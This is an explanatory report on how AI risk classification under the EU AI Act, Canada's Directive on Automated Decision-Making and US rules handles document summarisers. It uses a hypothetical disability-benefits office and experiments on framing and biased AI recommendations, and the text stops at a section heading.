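# Monitoring the real-world effects of AI systems after risk classification

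## Risk tiers and the influence of AI outputs on decisions

Some laws on artificial intelligence sort AI systems into risk tiers before deployment. A system's tier determines which duties apply, from documentation, testing and human oversight in a high tier to a short notice to users or nothing in a low one. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and places few duties on the rest. This sorting, called pre-deployment classification, relies mainly on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work.

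A risk tier is a forecast of how a system will affect decisions, and it can be wrong even when the system works exactly as described. For example, someone who reads an AI summary may decide differently from someone who reads the original documents, even though the summarising tool recommends nothing and looks harmless when it is classified. Finding out whether this happens requires evidence from after deployment.

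### Why regulators sort systems before use

Cost is one reason to sort AI systems into risk tiers. Fully testing and documenting every spam filter would be expensive and protect hardly anyone, and regulators with limited staff want to focus on systems that could do serious damage. *Risk levels*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI Act treats risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. By that measure, the vast majority of AI applications, including customer-service chatbots and product suggestions, present no particular risk. The Act's preamble likewise calls for proportionate rules, which should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems can generate, according to the European Commission's *Recital 26* page.

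Legal certainty also matters, because a provider has to know its duties before it builds and sells a product, and a public office has to know them before it signs a contract. If the tier depended on how people turned out to use the system, neither would know them in time.

Whoever assigns a risk tier early has a description of the system's purpose and perhaps some test results, but no record of decisions made using it. The tests also have limits. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, notes that evaluations before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to outputs, and that new or unintended uses appear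 after release.

Risk classification has to use an AI tool's stated purpose as a proxy for its effect. This is sensible, since a tool that sorts spam is less likely to seriously harm someone than a tool that sorts benefit claimants. The proxy is least reliable when the purpose sounds clerical and the person reading the output has power over someone else.

### A hypothetical benefits office

An office that decides claims for a disability payment might use a language model, an AI system that generates text, to summarize each claimant's file of forms, medical letters and appointment records. An officer reads the short summary, can open the full file, and grants or refuses the claim. The provider describes the product as a tool for condensing documents. In this hypothetical case, the product is placed in a low risk tier under legal tests that depend partly on material influence, which means that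 an output affects the substance of a decision and so its outcome.

One claimant has a spinal injury and depression. His doctor writes that he cannot stand for more than twenty minutes. He missed two of six office appointments and called ahead both times. He looks after his grandson two afternoons a week, and during an earlier claim he went back to work for eight months. Here are two summaries of his file.

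> **Summary A.** The claimant has a spinal injury and depression, and his doctor writes that he cannot stand for more than twenty minutes. He attended four of six appointments and called ahead about the other two.

> **Summary B.** The claimant missed two of six appointments and looks after his grandson two afternoons a week. He reports a spinal injury and depression, and he returned to work for eight months during an earlier claim.

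Every statement in both summaries is true, and a checker comparing them with the file line by line would pass them. But an officer reading Summary A would see a sick man who keeps the office informed, while an officer reading Summary B would see someone who skips appointments and is fit enough to look after a child.

Some accuracy checks count missing information as an error, and such a check would probably catch the omission of the doctor's letter from Summary B. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that, in a pilot of a tool that summarises asylum interviews, technical specialists read every summary before use and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. But a two-sentence summary has to leave out most of a file. Summary A omits the grandson and the eight months of work, and an officer assessing capacity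 for work would want to know about both. A completeness check can't settle which omissions are errors, because that depends on which facts should affect the decision, which is for the officer to judge.

Language models can summarise the same care record differently depending on the person's gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took care records for 617 older people from a London local authority, made a copy of each with only the person's gender changed, and had several models summarise both versions. In summaries by Google's Gemma, a man had a "complex medical history" while a woman with the same conditions had a "medical history". One man's summary named delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's version called "health complications". The models rarely added medical terms, and about 1.6 million checks across all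 of them found only 18 that were absent from the source. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in themes, sentiment or word counts, so the problem depends on the model. Gemma and Llama 3 were both small models from 2024, and the study compared texts but did not measure whether anyone's care changed.

Such an office is also plausible. The asylum tool went into operation in April 2026. Since at least autumn 2026, caseworkers at the UK body that bars unsuitable people from working with children have received about 1,200 referrals a month with an AI summary at the top, according to *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026). Illingworth found no published accuracy figure.

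### How an output moves a decision without recommending anything

Summary A and Summary B differ first in *selection*, the choice of which facts to include. Selection also involves *omission*, which needs a separate name because the reader cannot see what was left out. An officer can question a sentence she doubts, but nothing in Summary B shows her that the two telephone calls are missing. Campaigners at the Open Rights Group object to the asylum tools for this reason. They argue that software that writes new text, instead of retrieving existing text, can filter out facts that bear on the decision.

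The order of facts in a summary matters too. Summary B opens with the missed appointments, so the officer reads about the injury with those already in mind. Language models may also favor the opening of a source text when they summarize it. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) divided news interviews and product reviews into thirds and measured how closely each summary resembled each third. About one summary in twenty was closer to the opening third than to the middle third by more than a set margin. The overall tone changed between source and summary in about a fifth of cases. The study tested older models and used another model to judge tone, so its figures only roughly indicate how often summaries change the emphasis or tone of a source, and they don't measure how often decisions change as a result.

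*Wording* is the choice between phrases such as "his doctor writes" and "he reports". Both are true of the spinal injury if the claimant mentioned it on his form and his doctor confirmed it, but only "his doctor writes" makes the injury sound like established fact.

A *default* is a setting that takes effect unless somebody changes it. If the office's software fills in six months as the time to the next review on each decision form, many claimants will probably be reviewed in six months, including some for whom an officer would have chosen two years if the box had been blank.

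A *flag* marks a case for attention, so it works earlier than the others and determines whether there is a decision at all. New Zealand's accident compensation agency uses a model that scans medical notes and conversations with claimants for people who may no longer qualify for weekly payments. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) reports that staff reviewed 2,117 flagged claims between June and late November 2026, and that the tool helped drive a sharp rise in suspensions. The UK's benefits department, which is testing a model that picks claims for review, stresses that staff will make all the decisions, according to *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Staff may well make all the decisions, but two claimants with identical circumstances can still fare differently if the model flags only one of them.

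### Framing, anchoring and automation bias

Such outputs can produce a *framing effect*, a change in a decision caused by how the same facts are worded, ordered or emphasised. In the classic demonstration, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. People chose differently when the outcome was described as "200 saved" than when it was described as "400 die", though the two outcomes are the same. *CogBias* (2026) reports that later reviews found the effect robust and moderate in size.

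The two benefits summaries are a mixed case by that strict standard, because each contains facts that the other lacks. An officer who refuses the claim after reading Summary B may be responding to the framing, the different information, or both. This distinction matters more to someone designing an experiment than to the claimant.

*Anchoring* is the tendency for a person's judgement to shift towards the first figure or judgement they see. If a summary mentions that a previous assessor put the claimant's need for help at ten hours a week, the officer's estimate will tend to be closer to ten than it otherwise would, even if she thinks the old assessment was poor.

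*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose the model's summary incorrectly lists four missed appointments for the claimant. The officer has seen the correct number in the attendance record, but she still writes "four" in the refusal letter. Asking officers to check summaries against the file is a reasonable defence against this kind of error because they can find the contradiction. It is a weaker defence against Summary B, which doesn't contradict anything in the file.

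AI outputs can influence decisions for the better. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants with medical training or experience answered more medical exam questions correctly after reading an AI analysis than before, although a small share switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A good summary might also lead the benefits officer to a document she would have missed. The office has to look at decisions in each deployment to find out whether the influence is for better or worse.

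### Performance monitoring and effect monitoring

*Performance monitoring* means checking after deployment whether a system's outputs are still accurate. *Effect monitoring* means checking how the system changes decisions and what happens to people. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, similarly distinguishes tracking metrics such as accuracy from asking whether a model has its intended impact in the real world.

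An AI tool's measured performance can stay the same while the decisions it influences change. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month. It refused 300 of them before it began using AI summaries of claim files, and now it refuses 360. Each month, staff check 200 summaries against the files and find that 196 have no errors. Performance monitoring would show 98% accuracy every month, even if refusals rose to 500.

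The 60 extra refusals are a reason to investigate, but they do not prove that the tool caused them. The mix of claimants may have changed, or the ministry may have tightened its guidance in the same month. The office needs to know the *measured influence*, which is the difference in decisions between comparable cases with and without the AI output. If officers working without summaries refuse 33% of comparable cases in the same month, the measured influence is 36 minus 33, or three percentage points, and something else explains the other half of the rise.

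An average can also hide the effect completely. If the summaries raise the refusal rate from 30% to 35% for women and lower it from 30% to 25% for men, and equal numbers of each apply, the overall rate stays at 30%. Rickman's findings are a reason to check for that pattern. Even an accurately measured rise in refusals doesn't show whether the additional refusals were mistakes, which may be discovered only months later, if the claimant appeals.

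In the asylum pilot, the Home Office checked the summaries for accuracy and logged 334 cases decided with the tool and 95 without it. It found similar decision quality in a sample from each group, and no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality. This is more than many deployers attempt, but the numbers were too small to test for differences across all characteristics, and the comparison covered only summaries that specialists had already vetted. None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced them, but this is weak reassurance because they could not know what they would have decided after reading a different summary. When asked in April 2026 how the department monitors the early use of its tools, the minister cited quality checks on interviews and decisions, expert testing and an inbox for reporting errors, in an answer reproduced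 in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). These measures are useful, but an error inbox will not pick up accurate summaries that influence decisions.

Part of the difficulty is that different organisations hold different data. In health care, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track a product's drift and stability while the organisations that adopt it monitor safety in use, and data silos may hinder monitoring across organisations. The benefits office has the same split, since the provider may know a good deal about its model's summaries but nothing about refusals. The terms for types of monitoring are also unsettled. Of the six categories that Rao and colleagues propose, "functionality" corresponds roughly to performance monitoring, while effect monitoring falls partly under "human factors" and partly under "large-scale impacts", and neither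 definition mentions the decisions people make with an output.

Four instruments can supply the evidence after deployment. A *scheduled review* reassesses a system and its risk tier at set dates or after set changes, such as a new version of the model. *Continuous monitoring* collects data on the outputs or effects of a system throughout its use. An *incident report* describes a particular malfunction or harm to the provider, a regulator or a shared database. An *audit* examines a system or its operator against stated criteria, using internal or outside reviewers. Incident reports suit the benefits office least well. Rao and colleagues cite the worry that harm spread over thousands of people may be unobservable in any single case, and a claimant refused because of Summary B cannot know that Summary A was also possible.

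## How rules classify a system before it is used

A law that classifies AI systems before use has to define their influence on decisions before anyone has observed it. EU lawmakers listed kinds of task that they expected to have little effect on decisions. Canada's federal government covers almost any tool that helps an official decide something about a person, then scores it with a questionnaire. Several American rules depend on how heavily the decision-maker relies on the output. The benefits office's summariser can be classified differently under each approach.

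### Which systems are on the EU's high-risk list

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists the Act's four levels of risk as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check, which can include surgical robots. Article 6(2) covers the uses named in Annex III of the Act, and is the relevant route for tools that help officials or employers make decisions about people.

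Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. A system in one of these areas can be high-risk only if its use is on that area's closed list. For benefits, the list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026, is the most detailed guide to the list. It gives sickness and invalidity benefits as examples of essential assistance, so a disability payment would almost certainly count.

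Whether a system is on the list depends on the use its provider intends. The Commission explains in the draft that human involvement doesn't affect this, since an officer's presence doesn't change what the system is for. A provider therefore can't lower the tier simply by requiring an officer to approve every output. Actual use doesn't affect the tier either, because the provider must determine it before selling the system or putting it into service.

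If a company sells a summariser as suitable for all kinds of office work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding use on benefit claims in the terms of service would not be enough to exclude it if the sales brochure showed a benefits office using the product. An office that turns a tool sold for another purpose into a high-risk system may also take on the provider's legal duties.

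A provider also cannot avoid a high-risk classification by splitting a system into harmless pieces. Suppose one module extracts dates from a claimant's file, another writes a summary and a third suggests a decision. If their joint outputs materially influence the decision, the Commission would assess all three as a single system, even if the date extractor would be exempt on its own. The same applies to AI agents that work together on a high-risk task.

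The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Business groups object that the draft leaves legal uncertainties and could put too many systems in the high-risk tier, according to *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026), published when the consultation closed in July. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The classification will not have its full legal effect until the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. An amendment in 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

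### The four exemptions

A system on the list can still avoid the high-risk tier. Article 6(3), which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". In practice, a system qualifies if its provider intends it for any one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
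- improving the result of an activity that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions or departures from them, so long as the system isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review
- a preparatory task for an assessment on the Annex III list

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to be exempt. The European Commission writes in the draft that there is no separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk, or any risk, and it accepts that some risks might remain. It also wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, bearing in mind that an exempt system should not materially influence the outcome. Providers therefore have to consider material influence when they interpret the conditions, but they don't have to measure it.

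The exemption for *narrow procedural tasks* covers work such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for, converting scanned visa documents into text, filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates. A system loses this exemption if it makes value judgements about material that matters to the decision. Labelling a document "useful" or "less useful", scoring it or ranking it is enough. The visa filing tool also must not filter out or hide documents. This part of the draft comes close to describing a framing effect, since marking one letter as useful probably changes which letter the officer reads first, even though the label doesn't assess the visa application itself.

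The exemption for *improving completed work* applies only if a person has finished an activity and reached a result before the system refines it. A tool that corrects the grammar of a finished asylum decision qualifies, but one that adds a legal ground the officer never stated does not. The improvement must also leave the affected person's rights and economic position unchanged. Framing effects are less of a risk here because the officer makes the decision before the tool is used.

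*Pattern detection* also happens after a person has made a decision. The standard example is a system that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies. The Commission allows such a system a more substantive role than the other exempt tools, because a discrepancy it finds can lead a person to reopen the original assessment. The reviewer then has to consider everything that went into that assessment, along with the system's result. A benefits office could use such a tool to find out whether its pattern of refusals had changed, provided the tool didn't propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate individual officers.

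The exemption for *preparatory tasks* matters most for summaries. Typical examples of these tasks are indexing, searching and linking files, and the preamble requires their possible impact on the later assessment to be very low. The Commission considers the task's role in the decision-making process and how close it is to the final human decision. It distinguishes general input, such as supplementary information, from a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A system that recommends refusal is not preparatory, but one that points a benefits officer to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines is, because it neither analyses nor evaluates the case.

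This leaves a wide gap between giving general information and recommending or evaluating something. The benefits summariser is in that gap because its output is about one particular man but doesn't recommend or evaluate anything, at least not openly.

A system on the list that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability, behaviour or performance at work. It must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling. The Commission gives the example of a tool that checks past recruitment decisions for inconsistencies. Such a tool might be exempt as pattern detection, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

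The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It has to record the system's intended purpose, why the system is on the list, which exemption applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile people. It must also register the system in an EU database, but an exempt system otherwise avoids the high-risk duties. An authority can later check the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules. The record doesn't have to include evidence of how officers decide when they see the system's output.

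### How the Commission classifies summaries

The draft gives several examples of systems that summarise documents or conversations. The European Commission exempts most of those meant for administrative offices but is more cautious about those meant for judges.

| What the system summarises | Treatment in the draft | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reports, for an officer deciding on healthcare benefits | Exempt | The system only summarises, and the officer must review the relevant information in the reports |
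| A conversation between an officer and a benefits applicant | Exempt | The officer is present and can check the summary |
| An asylum interview | Exempt | The summary is neutral and doesn't suggest next steps or outcomes |
| Published judgments in a public case-law database | Exempt | This is a narrow procedural task |
| A court hearing, where the system summarises or selects the key arguments | May be high-risk | The system does more than transcribe |
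| Legal sources, where the system also identifies the relevant legal aspects for a judge | Likely high-risk | The system helps the judge to interpret facts or law |

The exemption for medical reports is the closest match to the benefits office. It is based on the claims that summarising is a limited activity and that the officer will review the relevant information in the original reports. The second claim is about how people behave. Reviewing the originals is a sensible safeguard, and it would protect the claimant well if officers did it every time. But offices usually buy a summariser to save reading time, and an officer with a long queue has an obvious reason to rely on the summary. If she stops opening the reports after a month, the provider's description of the product stays the same.

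The exemption for conversations has a firmer basis, because an officer who took part in an interview can compare the summary with her own memory and might notice that it left out an important answer. She can't make that comparison for a medical letter she has never seen.

For asylum interviews, the exemption depends on neutrality. A system loses it if it adds elements the applicant never mentioned, assesses credibility or links the applicant's statements to the legal framework. These exclusions are good and would catch some harmful summaries, but not one that leaves out a true and important statement or puts the most damaging statement first. In a different example, about lie-detection tools, the Commission describes harmless interview summaries as "neutral" and "non-prioritised". A short summary probably cannot be strictly non-prioritised, because the system has to choose what to keep.

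The Commission is stricter about filing tools. An AI tool that organises an asylum case file is exempt if it uses fixed categories, doesn't rank the materials by importance and doesn't omit any items. A summariser omits most of what it reads. If hiding a document from an officer influences her, leaving its contents out of a summary could too, especially if the summary is all she reads. One could reply that the document remains in the file and she can open it, but then the exemption again depends on whether she actually opens it.

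The Commission would treat a hiring tool that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories as preparatory. Software that shows a candidate's unaltered employment history may not be on the high-risk list at all. A tool is high-risk if it produces competence profiles that affect who is shortlisted, because analysis that influences access to the next stage works as a filter. A tool that writes three-line CV summaries could be preparatory or high-risk, depending on how the recruiter uses them.

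The wording of Annex III gives a basis for treating courts more strictly, because it covers systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law. Someone who selects the key arguments from a hearing is already doing part of that work. But an officer who decides a disability claim also interprets facts, so it is hard to find a reason why selection should matter so much more in a courtroom. The best reason is probably that Annex III describes the benefits use as evaluating eligibility, which sounds less like reading a file than interpreting facts does.

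### The benefits summariser under the EU test

Under the AI Act, the provider of the benefits office's tool would first have to decide whether the tool's stated purpose, condensing documents, includes evaluating eligibility for benefits. It probably does if the company sells the tool to benefits offices, or presents it as suitable for any office without excluding such uses. The European Commission places its own medical-report summariser on the list for a similar reason.

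The provider would then look for an exemption and rely on the medical-report example. In that example the officer must review the relevant information in the reports, while the officer in the hypothetical office can open the full file but doesn't have to. The provider could fix this by adding an instruction that officers read the file before they decide. The summariser would then probably be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, even though officers might go on working exactly as before.

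Finally, repeating facts from the file, such as the missed appointments and the grandson in Summary B, is probably not profiling. If the model had written that the claimant "has a poor attendance record and appears able to work", that would have been an assessment of his reliability and health. If a provider intended its tool to write such sentences, the system would be high-risk and could not be exempted. But an officer could easily draw the same conclusions from Summary B alone.

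So the tool as a whole would probably be exempt, whether it tends to produce summaries like A or like B. The provider could know this before the first claim arrived, which is an advantage. But the result would be the same even if the summaries led officers to refuse more claims.

### Canada's wider scope

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use a system to make, or help make, an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a decision as partially automated even when the system only provides information to an officer who then decides. The guide lists summaries alongside scores and recommendations, and one of its examples of a covered activity is generating a summary of relevant client information so that officers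 can determine eligibility for a program.

That example describes the benefits office almost exactly. If the office were part of a Canadian federal department, its summariser would be in scope, even if the provider called it a document tool or promised that officers would read the file. Summarising a news article for colleagues would be out of scope, as would checking that all the mandatory fields on a form are filled in. Scope depends on whether the system replaces or assists human judgement in a decision about a client, and the technology makes little difference. A simple set of rules can be in scope if it replaces judgement, while a calculation that follows published formulas is not.

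The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, or any province or private company. It applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and to older ones that they have significantly modified. Chinook, the software that Canada's immigration department built in 2018 to display visa applications in a spreadsheet, predates the cut-off. Retraining a model counts as a significant modification only if it significantly affects the system's analytical capabilities or functioning. This could be hard to judge for a summariser, because a retrained model might summarise just as accurately but put different facts first.

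The rules cover pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, but not laboratory tests on sample data. An office therefore can't postpone classification by calling its first thousand claims an experiment.

### How the Canadian questionnaire assigns a level

Once a system is in scope, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, dated May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk, worth at most 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth at most 77. Staff answer them at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and must later review their answers on a schedule.

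The risk points come from six areas:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The department adds up the risk points to get the raw impact score. It deducts 15% from that score if its mitigation answers received at least 80% of the available mitigation points. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. A system at 25% or below is at Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate impact), 51% to 75% is Level III (high impact), and 76% or above is Level IV (very high impact). Higher levels have stricter requirements, for example on peer review and human involvement.

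Suppose the benefits office's answers give the summariser a raw score of 48 out of 169, or 28.4%, which is Level II. If the office also earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it passes the 80% threshold and the score falls by 15% to 40.8. That is 24.1% of the maximum, so the summariser drops to Level I. Any raw score from 44 to 49 would drop a level in the same way.

The office can earn mitigation points by consulting people, checking the quality of its data, keeping audit trails, offering a way to challenge decisions and protecting privacy. Rewarding this work is reasonable, since a good appeals process, for instance, protects a claimant from a bad decision. But the same model could be writing the same summaries for the same officers before and after the deduction. Nobody has checked how the tool affects decisions, so it is strange to describe it as having "little to no impact".

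The form's treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. The Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure about, but it can understate risk, so a department that has looked closely at its tool can end up with a higher level than one that hasn't. For example, a system that would score 46 points, or 27.2%, with full knowledge would be at Level II. If the department can't answer questions that account for four of those points, the score is 42, or 24.9%, and the system is at Level I.

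This problem is particularly likely to affect a summariser. At the design stage, an office probably knows whether its tool handles medical data, and it can say how serious and how reversible a refusal would be. It is much less likely to know how the summaries will affect different groups of claimants. The assessment does cover how the system performs for clients with a range of identity factors, and a conscientious office could run tests like Rickman's, which changed only the gender in each care record. An office that hasn't run such tests may have to answer "unknown", which would lower its score.

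The published descriptions of the six areas suggest that most of the points concern the stakes of the decision, the sensitivity of the data and the nature of the technology. These are good reasons to be careful with a system, but they don't measure how much it influences decisions. A tool that strongly influences decisions on minor permits could score lower than one that barely affects serious decisions. The Canadian approach is still the better of the two at catching the benefits summariser, because it rests on the assumption that a summary can matter and requires the department to consider the consequences. The level can also change if a later assessment brings new information.

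### American tests of how much an output counts

The White House budget office used a different threshold in memo M-25-21, its April 2025 instructions to federal agencies. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The budget office presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including decisions on requests for important federal benefits, but an agency can conclude that a particular tool doesn't meet the definition.

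A summary could change many decisions without being the principal basis for any of them. For example, an officer weighs a claimant's medical evidence, which is strong but not conclusive, along with his own account and his work history, and is close to granting the claim. Then she remembers the missed appointments at the top of the summary and refuses. If asked for the principal basis of her decision, she would sincerely say that the medical evidence was insufficient. An agency that relied on such explanations could conclude that the summariser was not high-impact.

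Colorado's 2024 AI law set a lower threshold. In its original form, it covered systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. An output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. The benefits summary fits this test much better, because a fact that tips a close case can alter the outcome even if it is not the main reason. But the law also excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks, so a provider could have made the same argument as in the EU. Lawmakers later postponed the law and reopened debate about its contents, so the 2024 wording is useful here as an example of a test, not as a guide to a company's present duties.

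California's privacy regulator chose a narrower test in the business rules it approved in 2025. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If a private insurer used the summariser and its staff met all three requirements, these rules would not cover the tool. Employment rules from the state's civil rights regulator are much broader and include computer processes that only facilitate a human decision. New York City's hiring law falls in between, covering tools that substantially assist or replace discretionary decisions.

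California's privacy test at least describes what a person has to do to be properly involved, so an auditor could check that involvement by looking at whether staff opened other documents and how often they departed from the output. But a staff member could meet every requirement and still be influenced by the order of the facts in the summary. She may read the whole file carefully after the summary has given her an impression of the claimant.

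### Medical summaries and the FDA exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must display or analyse medical information, support or offer recommendations to a health professional, and let the professional independently review the basis for any recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

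This works fairly well for a tool that recommends a drug and shows which guideline and test results it used, because the doctor can look at the reasons and disagree. It works less well for a summary, which makes no recommendation to review and is based on the entire patient record. The doctor can in principle read the whole record, but that makes the summary unnecessary.

In *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries Require More Than Accuracy*, a 2024 commentary in *JAMA*, Goodman, Yi and Morgan argued that even an accurate summary can influence a clinician's decision through what it includes and emphasises, and that a language model may produce different summaries of the same record. Yet a summarising tool could avoid FDA review as a medical device because it seems to do less than a tool that makes predictions or recommendations. The commentary called for clearer standards and for testing before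 such tools become routine in clinics.

The commentary describes what could happen and can't show how often it does, but it identifies a weakness in using recommendations as a sign of influence. Someone who receives a recommendation knows that the output supports a particular view and can resist it, whereas someone who reads a summary may think that she is looking at the facts and that the view she forms is entirely her own.

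### Should the intended purpose decide the tier?

Classifying a system by its purpose gives providers and buyers certainty in advance, and the AI Act's test has the same answer in every EU country. A test based on measured influence would be much less stable. The same summariser could have no effect in an office where officers read every file and a large effect in one where they are short of time. A provider with 300 customers might need 300 classifications, and each could change when a manager raised the monthly targets.

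Waiting for proof that a system changes decisions before classifying it as high-risk would also leave the first claimants unprotected, because an office can't measure a tool's influence until it has used the tool on real people. A purpose-based test can protect them from the first day. It works well for tools that score, rank or recommend, because few people doubt that such outputs affect decisions. The European Commission was also right not to let human approval lower a system's risk tier. Otherwise, almost any provider could avoid the high-risk duties by adding an "approve" button.

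The objection to the EU exemptions for preparatory tasks is that they assume these tasks don't materially influence decisions, when someone should measure whether they do. Once a provider shows that its tool performs a preparatory task, everyone treats the question of influence as settled, and no one has to compare decisions made with and without the tool.

In some of its examples, the Commission makes assumptions about how people will use a system. One example is a system that checks job applicants' backgrounds and gives them risk ratings. Human review is formally part of the process, but the Commission classifies the system as high-risk, partly because the ratings heavily influence who advances in practice. This seems very plausible, but the Commission cites no evidence for it in the example. With medical summaries, it makes the opposite assumption, that officers will review the reports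 and decide for themselves. This may also be right, but a summary's influence is less obvious from outside than a rating's, and would be hard to see even if it were large.

Some of the business groups' complaints are that too many systems would be classed as high-risk, and including every summariser would add to the number. Most summaries probably do no harm, and a small provider might abandon a useful product if it had to meet all the high-risk requirements. The uncertainty about summarisers' influence is therefore a weak argument for classing them all as high-risk, but a stronger one for treating an exemption as provisional until someone has checked how the tool affects decisions.

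Under Article 6 of the AI Act, the European Commission can add or modify exemptions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that systems on the Act's high-risk list pose no significant risk. It must delete an exemption if evidence of the same quality shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Measurements from benefits offices, hospitals and asylum agencies could therefore eventually change how the law treats summaries, but offices using exempt systems have the fewest legal reasons to collect them.

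## Experiments on how the framing of AI output changes decisions

Researchers can measure how an AI output influences decisions before any office relies on it. They give people the same cases, randomly assign each person a version of the output, and compare the groups' decisions. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the version they saw.

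The experiments so far partly support the legal tests, because people follow recommendations, including biased ones. But text without a recommendation can also change people's judgements, and less prescriptive advice is not always safer.

### Recommendations and flags on a crisis hotline

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight written summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, so one participant could read about a white man and another about an African-American man in the same situation.

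One group decided without AI. The others saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Some of them saw the output worded as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw a descriptive flag for risk of violence. The flag appeared exactly when the model would have recommended calling the police, so both versions gave the same information.

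The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means that race or religion made no difference.

| Participants and comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American v. white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American v. white | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
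| Non-experts, Muslim v. religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for biased recommendations are significantly above 1, and none of the others differs significantly from 1. For example, if clinicians would call the police on 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 means they would call the police on about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. Medical experience did not significantly reduce the effect.

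Adam and colleagues think that recommendations encouraged people to accept the model's output blindly, while flags left them able to correct it. Their other measurements fit this explanation. A biased recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, whereas a biased flag had no detectable effect. A participant who sees a flag for "risk of violence" still has to decide whether to send the police, and probably looks at the call again before deciding.

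But clinicians did follow the unbiased model's flags, which multiplied their odds of calling the police by 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model raised so many flags that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, a model with a subtler bias might have influenced them through flags as well.

### How far this supports the legal distinction

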